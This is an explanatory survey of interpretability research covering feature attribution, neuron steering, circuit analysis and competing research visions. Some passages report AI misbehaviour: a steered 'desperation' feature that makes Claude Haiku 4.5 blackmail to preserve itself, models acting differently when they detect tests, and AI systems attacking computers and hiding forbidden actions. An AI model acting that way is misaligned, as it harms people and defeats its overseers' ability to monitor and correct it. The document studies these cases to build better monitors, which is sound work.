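On the prompt "What is the color of grass?", two features, A and B, were active on the same token in similar middle layers. Both responded to text about green, and all of their top unembeds were related to green. Inhibiting B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting A did not change it.

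To explain the difference, Anthropic listed the later features that Feature A and Feature B each most strongly promote or suppress. The ranking, called TWERA, adjusts the strength of the weight connection between two features for how often they are active together. Without this adjustment, features that never occur together could rank highly. Feature A's connections led to features for writing colour codes, such as one that predicts the next digit of a hexadecimal code. Feature B's led to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model output "green".

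If feature A represents green as a number, it should matter when the question calls for a number. Anthropic asked "What is the hex value of green?", and inhibiting A changed the answer from 00FF00, the code for green, to 0000FF, the code for blue. This is strong evidence because the connections suggested in advance a prompt on which an apparently inert feature would affect the answer. It also shows that A's failure to steer was specific to the other question. Top unembeds are the same for both questions, so they can't show this.

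Anthropic then assembled ten groups of three to five features. In each group, the features looked alike by their activating examples and top unembeds, but inhibiting only one of them changed the answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates by how likely each was to be the one that worked. Anthropic varied the information it received and scored each ranking as

$$\text{normalised rank} = \frac{\text{rank given to the correct feature} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

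so 0 is perfect and random ordering averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank | Average place among four |
|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | 0.457 | 2.4 |
| Examples and top unembeds | 0.446 | 2.3 |
| Examples and downstream features | 0.381 | 2.1 |
| Examples, top unembeds and downstream features | 0.355 | 2.1 |

The last column converts each score to an average rank in a group of four, where chance would give 2.5. Top unembeds hardly helped and downstream features helped more, but even with everything available, the average rank was closer to chance than to perfect.

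One group of features concerned the colour of a sapphire. The first feature was about naming blue, the second about red, green and blue as a set of colour channels, and the third about colour in general. Of the three, only the first changed "blue" to "red" when inhibited. The downstream features also made the second feature's activating examples easier to understand, because they drew attention to the colour channels.

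Ten groups is a very small sample. Opus ranked each group six to ten times with the features in different orders, which evens out any preference for a position in the list but doesn't add groups. Moving the correct feature from last place to first in a single group would change the average by about 0.1, more than the improvement from 0.457 to 0.381. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

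The choice of groups also made top unembeds look less useful than they generally are, because Anthropic chose features with such similar lists that the lists could barely distinguish them. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives a better idea of how much the lists reveal in other cases. It selected features with coherent top tokens, removed them one at a time, and measured the change in the logit of each feature's top token. The changes were larger than for matched features. The median change in the whole next-token distribution, measured by KL divergence, was 0.02–0.38 for the selected features and at most 0.005 for the matched ones. The logit measure ignores the sign of the change, so it shows that these features affect their top tokens' logits but not that removing a feature always lowers the logit.

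A feature's effect on the logits can also vary between contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that a feature can make a coherent causal contribution without pushing the logits in the same direction across contexts. The two prompts about green are a simple case. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) looked for properties that predict which features steer cleanly. The candidates included a feature's direct effect on the logits, how often it is active, and which other features are active with it. The best predictor differed between models, so a threshold that works for one model should be tested before it is used on another.

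### The "desperation" pair

Anthropic also tried downstream features on a safety problem. In a version of the blackmail scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises that it is being tested and refuses to take part. An auditor who wants to know whether some internal state could change this behaviour may find several features related to desperation that have similar top unembeds and activating examples.

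Only one of the candidate features had downstream connections that suggested experiencing desperation and acting on it. The others connected to features for discussing desperation. Adding the first feature made the model blackmail to preserve itself, but adding any of the others did not. This distinction is useful to auditors because a monitor built on one of the others might raise an alarm whenever a user mentions desperation and miss the state that can lead to blackmail.

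However, this evidence comes from only one scenario and one successful feature, and deciding that a connection is about acting rather than discussing takes some interpretation. In the colour experiment, the question about hexadecimal codes provided a further check. A comparable check here would be to find a prompt on which one of the "discussing" features changes what the model writes about desperation, but not what it does.

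### Neurons as steering vectors

Single neurons avoid one difficulty with features because their output vectors are part of the model and don't depend on a trained dictionary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied these output vectors rather than the inputs that activate the neurons, which are often unrelated to the outputs. They interpreted the vectors with the Jacobian lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

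In Llama-3.1-8B, a neuron in layer 28 promotes "John" on a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, and an automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron's activation is negative on both prompts, so it adds its output vector with the sign reversed. A researcher who read the vector without checking the sign of the activation would get the wrong list of tokens.

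Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still have two meanings, since it might add one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. The lens could also miss a second concept that no single token names. But Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible conclusion with a different method in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They grouped the activations of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by the circuits they took part in, and found that most neurons had either a single function or one that mattered far more than the rest.

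Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This is compatible with the near-zero output scores of early features in Gemma, because the two results measure different things. A vector can mean "primary" throughout the model and still lead to "school", because a later layer uses it to predict the next word. The Jacobian lens is also better suited than the plain unembedding to vectors from the middle of a model.

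Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, then used the vectors for steering. They call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because it adds a fixed vector with a strength that depends on the context, much as Astra's edited neurons did in Qwen. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on their activating passages, automated descriptions and lens readouts. In open-weight models, the chosen neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods, which is a practical advantage because the neurons need no additional training or labels. They usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but generally better than keyword search. The steering result doesn't show how much the lens readouts helped, because the selection also used information about what activates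 each neuron.

A neuron whose vector steers well may still matter little in an ordinary run. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. Larger models also seem to use more neurons per prediction. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to at most 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, though the largest model kept a smaller share of its neurons.

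## How the two tools relate to circuit analysis

Anthropic could tell its two "green" features apart only by looking at which later features each one affected, which is a small piece of circuit analysis. Many studies that use attribution or steering never trace these connections. Researchers still tend to call them mechanistic interpretability, though whether the label fits depends on what "mechanistic" means.

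### What "mechanistic" means

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic". The narrow technical definition covers research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, at the level of its intermediate representations. The broad technical definition covers any research that describes a model's internals. The narrow cultural definition covers any work from the community that formed around the term, whatever its methods. The broad cultural definition covers all AI interpretability research.

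Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020, while studying image models. He wanted to set circuit analysis apart from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's output. Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition a year later, comparing the work to trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the term's drift to its broad technical meaning may have been inevitable, because nobody can reverse-engineer a network without inspecting its parts.

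Later definitions of mechanistic interpretability are broad enough to include more than circuit analysis. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the field's aim as understanding the computational mechanisms behind a network's capabilities in order to achieve concrete scientific and engineering goals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* covers circuits in one chapter and steering in another, and counts both as mechanistic.

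Some causality researchers want a much stricter standard, a complete causal pathway from the model's input to its output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude most early work in the field, including induction heads. An induction head can explain how a model continues "ABABA" with "B", but a complete account would also have to explain how the model recognises the repetition and how it gets from attending to the right token to producing "B". The standard would also exclude the Mary circuit, which leaves out MLPs that the model needs to choose the right name.

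Attribution and steering are clearly mechanistic in the broad technical sense. The narrow technical sense is harder to apply, because a study can intervene on a model's internals without finding a mechanism.

### Four questions to ask of an explanation

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses a definition by Ayonrinde and Jaburi that makes the narrow sense more precise. A mechanistic explanation has to be about the network itself, not, for example, the procedure that samples tokens from its probabilities. It also has to refer to real entities inside the model, make testable predictions, and trace a continuous chain of causes rather than only cite a correlation or a general law.

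A researcher can ask which components are involved, what each one computes, what causes the output and what will happen in new cases. The table compares the two tools with the Mary circuit.

| Question | Direct logit attribution | Steering | Mary circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which components? | Those that write towards the token | No answer | 26 attention heads |
| What does each compute? | Only what it writes | No answer | Detecting the repeat, redirecting attention, copying the other name |
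| What causes the output? | Direct effects only | The added vector changes it | Patching and ablation support the main steps |
| What happens in new cases? | A neuron's output vector promotes the same tokens whenever its activation has the same sign | The vector often works on similar prompts, with reversals | Changing the repeat signal should change which name wins |

On the Mary prompt, attribution finds the name movers but not the earlier heads that direct them to "Mary". A successful steering experiment shows that adding a vector at one layer changes the answer, but not how the later layers produce that change. It is also uncertain whether the vector is a "real entity" in the model, since very different vectors can have the same effect.

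Using both tools doesn't necessarily show how a representation affects the output. Suppose a vector for "John is the repeated name" makes a model favour "Mary". It might do so by reducing the name movers' attention to "John", or by directly raising the logit of "Mary". The steering result and the attributions from a run without steering would be the same in both cases.

### Tracing the path of a steering vector

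Calculating the attributions again during the steered run would distinguish the two cases. Let $d$ be the Mary-minus-John direction, and let $c_i$ and $c_i'$ be the outputs of a later component $i$ without and with steering. Before the final scaling,

$$\text{change in logit difference} = \alpha\, v \cdot d + \sum_i (c_i' - c_i) \cdot d$$

The first term is what the vector adds directly, and each term in the sum is one later component's response. For the toy model's vector $(1, 0, 1)$ at a strength of 1, the first term and the sum are both 2. If most of the change in a real model came from the name movers, the researcher could patch their attention weights to check whether the vector works by changing where they attend.

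*Small Vectors, Big Effects* trained vectors to improve reasoning and analyzed them in a similar way, using path patching and logit-lens readouts. The last-layer vector mostly acted on the first generated token, where it promoted openings such as "To" and "Step". The vector one layer earlier left attention patterns largely unchanged and worked through the MLP and the unembedding. Both vectors improve reasoning scores, so the scores alone would not have revealed this difference. The finding also suggests that the last-layer vector helps more by starting the answer well than by representing reasoning.

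### About a hundred neurons for subject and verb

Circuit studies rely on attribution to choose candidates and on steering to check them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used both tools this way on Llama 3.1 8B. They began with subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do", although the nearest noun is plural. They measured this preference as the logit difference between the two verb forms.

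Direct logit attribution would miss any neuron that acts through later layers, so they used a method called RelP, which follows all the paths from a neuron to the output except those that change attention weights. For a neuron with activation $f$ on the sentence and $f'$ on a version whose subject has the other number, the score is

$$\text{attribution} = (f - f')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f}$$

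where $m$ is the logit difference. RelP takes the derivative with every normalisation scale frozen, as direct logit attribution does for the final one. It also freezes the attention weights and treats each MLP's nonlinearity much as the R-lens does. One backward pass then scores every neuron. If a neuron in the toy model has the output vector $(0, 0, 1)$ and its activation changes by 2, its direct attribution is zero, but this method gives it a score of 4, because the later layer moves its output into a coordinate that favours "Mary".

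The heads that steer the name movers away from "John" do so by changing attention weights. RelP freezes those weights, so it would not attribute this effect to them. Even so, Arora and colleagues report that RelP outperformed the other attribution methods on MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues.

They ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, kept the highest-scoring ones and tested the result on 40 new pairs. Besides the faithfulness score that Mueller and colleagues use, they measured completeness, which tests what is left when the circuit is gone:

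$$\text{completeness} = \frac{m(\text{model without the circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. Both scores matter because a model may have two groups of neurons that can each produce the behaviour on their own. Keeping only one group would give perfect faithfulness, but removing that group would leave the behaviour intact, so its completeness score would be close to 1.

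About a hundred of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 brought both scores close to perfect. These circuits are as small as the ones Arora and colleagues found with sparse autoencoder features. Neurons looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of the neurons' activations. Circuits built from those coordinates were about a hundred times as large, probably because each neuron has its own nonlinear function, which gives it a separate role, whereas an output coordinate mixes contributions from all the neurons in the layer.

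Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and scored the links between them. They needed about 100,000 links to get above 80% faithfulness, which is too many for a person to read, although the list of neurons is short enough.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Arora and colleagues' second study used 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which Anthropic had earlier used to trace a circuit in one of its own models. On the Dallas question, attribution picked out 257 neurons. The researchers then chose 23 with particularly meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups.

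| Group | Neurons | Layers, counting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 |
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 |

To test the groups, they multiplied the activations of all the neurons in a group by a number $\alpha$ between −4 and 4. This is steering with a strength that depends on the context. If neuron $n$ has activation $f_n$ and output vector $w_n$, the edit changes the stream by

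$$\sum_n (\alpha - 1)\, f_n\, w_n$$

so an $\alpha$ of 0 removes the group's contribution and a negative $\alpha$ reverses it.

If the circuit is correct, suppressing different groups should have different effects. Suppressing "Texas" should leave the model naming a capital, but without the information about which state's, and it did answer with the capitals of other states. Suppressing "say a capital" should stop it from naming a capital. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes matched the groups' roles in the circuit. For most of the 50 questions, steering a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 made the state replace its capital as the top answer.

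Neither tool alone would have given this account. Direct logit attribution favours the last layers, so it would mainly find neurons like the "say Austin" group. Steering with a "Texas" vector might show that the answer depends on the state, but not which neurons turn a state into a capital. The circuit connects these facts and lets researchers predict what will happen when one step fails.

The 23 neurons are weaker evidence than their neat division into six groups makes them seem. Arora and colleagues picked them by hand from a much longer list, with Anthropic's categories already available, so a close match to those categories is less surprising. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. The researchers also chose a separate steering strength for each group. A stricter test would fix the strength in advance and compare each group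 with other neurons that have equally large attributions. Steering shows that a group affects the output, but it doesn't show that the 23 neurons would produce "Austin" without the other 234.

The circuit's nodes are all MLP neurons, so it doesn't include the attention heads that carry information from "Dallas" to the end of the question. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and call for better ways to group and describe them.

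### Whether the parts are readable

How far circuit analysis can go depends partly on whether neurons are sensible units of analysis. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that they mostly are. Cammarata, who worked with Olah on the early image circuits, now thinks they both misread the best-known example of a network packing unrelated concepts together. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations count separately) have one main job, and that 2–4% are not yet understood.

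In Cammarata's account, many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things are doing one job that has expanded over time. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job. If he is right, circuit analysis would not need a trained dictionary to supply its units, but it would still have to deal with very large numbers of them.

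In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe why the connections between features would be hard to read even if the features themselves were perfect. All features read from and write to the same residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features. Two features that never occur together can therefore have a large weight between them that does nothing useful. Someone reading the weights like a program would see an instruction that never runs or that slightly harms the result. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of these connections went unused over millions of tokens.

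This is one reason researchers usually trace a circuit on particular prompts, where they can see which connections are active. But it also limits how well the circuit predicts new cases, which is supposed to be its main advantage over attribution and steering.

### The case for full understanding

Two essays from December 2025 give opposing views on how much effort these difficulties deserve. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends trying to understand networks completely. His main argument is that future systems will probably look very different from current ones, and a researcher who knows why a safety method works has a better idea of which changes would break it. He compares working without this understanding to fixing software by switching settings until it runs, which gives no indication of when it will fail again.

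Understanding a model's mechanisms should also help when its behaviour can't distinguish between two hypotheses, such as whether it is well-behaved or only pretending to be. Gao likens behavioural experiments to adding print statements to a faulty program, since each one reveals a little and the resulting picture can be misleading. A debugger can expose several false assumptions at once, including ones the programmer hadn't thought to question.

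Gao also thinks that circuits are getting simpler. The heads in the Mary circuit have 1,664 channels in total, while his team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The team's test is also stricter, because it replaces everything outside the circuit with averages over all the training text rather than only over similar sentences. However, these circuits come from small models that the team trained from scratch to have sparse connections, which Gao accepts makes the comparison harder. He expects the methods to extend to existing models, but this is still a guess.

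Gao says that every current technique scores zero on the strongest available tests of understanding. He takes this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to measure progress. The zero scores also mean that the assurance he hopes for doesn't exist yet.

One commenter on the essay doubts that it ever will. Answering a question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the model that could change the answer. The commenter once hoped for good approximate arguments instead, but thinks that self-repair and heads that lower the correct answer's logit make those hard too. They still want others to pursue the ambitious programme, because its results seem more likely to apply to very different systems.

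### Starting from high-level representations

Other researchers think analysis should begin with representations rather than neurons and circuits. In "Representation Engineering" (2023), Zou and colleagues use representations to monitor and control high-level properties such as honesty. Their methods for finding and testing directions are much like those used for steering vectors.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue for this approach in "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability" (2025). They see large networks as complex systems, whose overall behaviour may have no short explanation in terms of their parts. An account of a huge model brief enough for a person to follow would have to leave out most of what the model does. Scientists in other fields study complex systems by looking for regularities at a higher level, and a meteorologist, for example, can usefully describe a storm without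 tracking individual molecules.

This is a good reason not to demand a neuron-by-neuron account of everything, but it is hard to know when one has found a real regularity. Pressure and temperature predict the weather even in places where nobody has tested them. A high-level theory of a model would similarly have to predict behavior in untested cases, and a direction that steers the model isn't enough for that. The theory needs stable laws for how such directions combine and what they do in new contexts. The reversals and format effects in steering experiments suggest that researchers don't have these laws yet.

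### Judging methods by results

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains why his team at Google DeepMind has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team was disappointed by its own progress and that of others. Most existing techniques also struggle with the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models, long chains of thought and agents in complicated environments.

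The team now starts from a goal that would help advanced AI go well and picks a proxy task, an objective test it can run today to track progress towards that goal. Examples include finding the hidden goal of a model trained to have one, and predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. The team first tries simple methods such as prompting, steering and probing, and turns to more complicated ones only if these fail.

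The team's experience with sparse autoencoders is the best argument for testing what interpretability tools are useful for. Nanda says he learned little from the first half of 2024, when the team tried to make autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately. The team learned much more once it asked how autoencoders could be used. They were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model, but steering vectors and linear probes worked better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. Nanda's other main example is the evaluation-awareness audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where he thinks ambitious reverse-engineering didn't help.

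The proxy task has to represent the real goal well, though, which can be hard to check. In that audit, a team that chose its vectors only to reduce mentions of tests could have left much of the model's awareness of being tested intact.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. Gao's essay had cited the team's circuit tracing as another ambitious approach, which gives up some rigour to work on the largest models. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that the team had shifted much of its effort from fully explaining networks to safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also studies models' reasoning at other levels of abstraction.

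The reasons are partly practical. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" when they did so. Models are also doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading a model's text will therefore catch fewer problems, which makes monitoring its activations more urgent.

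Lindsey also says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, whereas translating its internal activity into text has proved tractable. Anthropic already bases some production monitors on such translations, although they aren't reliable enough to be its main defence. The change of priorities shows what two leading laboratories consider most useful now, but it is weaker evidence of what ten more years of work on circuits could achieve.

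### Trusting a method without knowing how it works

Gao and Nanda disagree about whether researchers can trust a method in untested conditions when nobody knows why it works. They disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest, since Gao doesn't deny that simple methods give useful results and Nanda doesn't claim that reverse-engineering should stop.

The evidence from steering supports some of Gao's worry, because in two cases past success did not predict failure. Goyal and Daumé's vectors passed the usual checks but made models easier to jailbreak, and the NormBank vectors did well until the answer letters changed.

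But researchers found both failures without a circuit, by testing more varied inputs. For NormBank, they could also explain most of the effect by measuring how strongly each vector acted on the letters' logits, which takes little more than attribution. So knowing a little about the mechanism may sometimes be enough to predict where a method will fail. This is a reason to routinely check a steering vector's path through the model, even when the goal isn't to explain the whole model.

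More varied testing can't settle every case. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, evaluators struggle to reproduce the conditions that matter. Knowing the mechanism would be most useful in such cases, but current circuit methods are weakest on long and complicated behaviour of this kind.

Understanding a model may not bring the expected robustness. Nanda's team predicted that a probe built from a few interpretable autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. The result is evidence against a popular argument for interpretable features, but it is weaker evidence about circuits, because a probe with interpretable inputs still doesn't explain the model's own computation.

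By contrast, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives an example of circuit knowledge that did carry over to another architecture. The discovery of induction heads in transformers led to better state space models, which summarise earlier text in a state of fixed size. Knowing that copying from earlier text mattered helped designers build that ability into these models. This is real generalisation, though designing a model with a known ability is easier than predicting how a deployed one might fail.

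A direct test would start with steering vectors that work equally well on familiar prompts. One group would trace each vector's circuit and predict when the vector will fail, while another would put the same effort into behavioural tests and make predictions from those. Both groups would then check their predictions on new kinds of input. Anthropic's downstream-feature experiment comes closest, but it used only familiar kinds of questions, which are the easier case.
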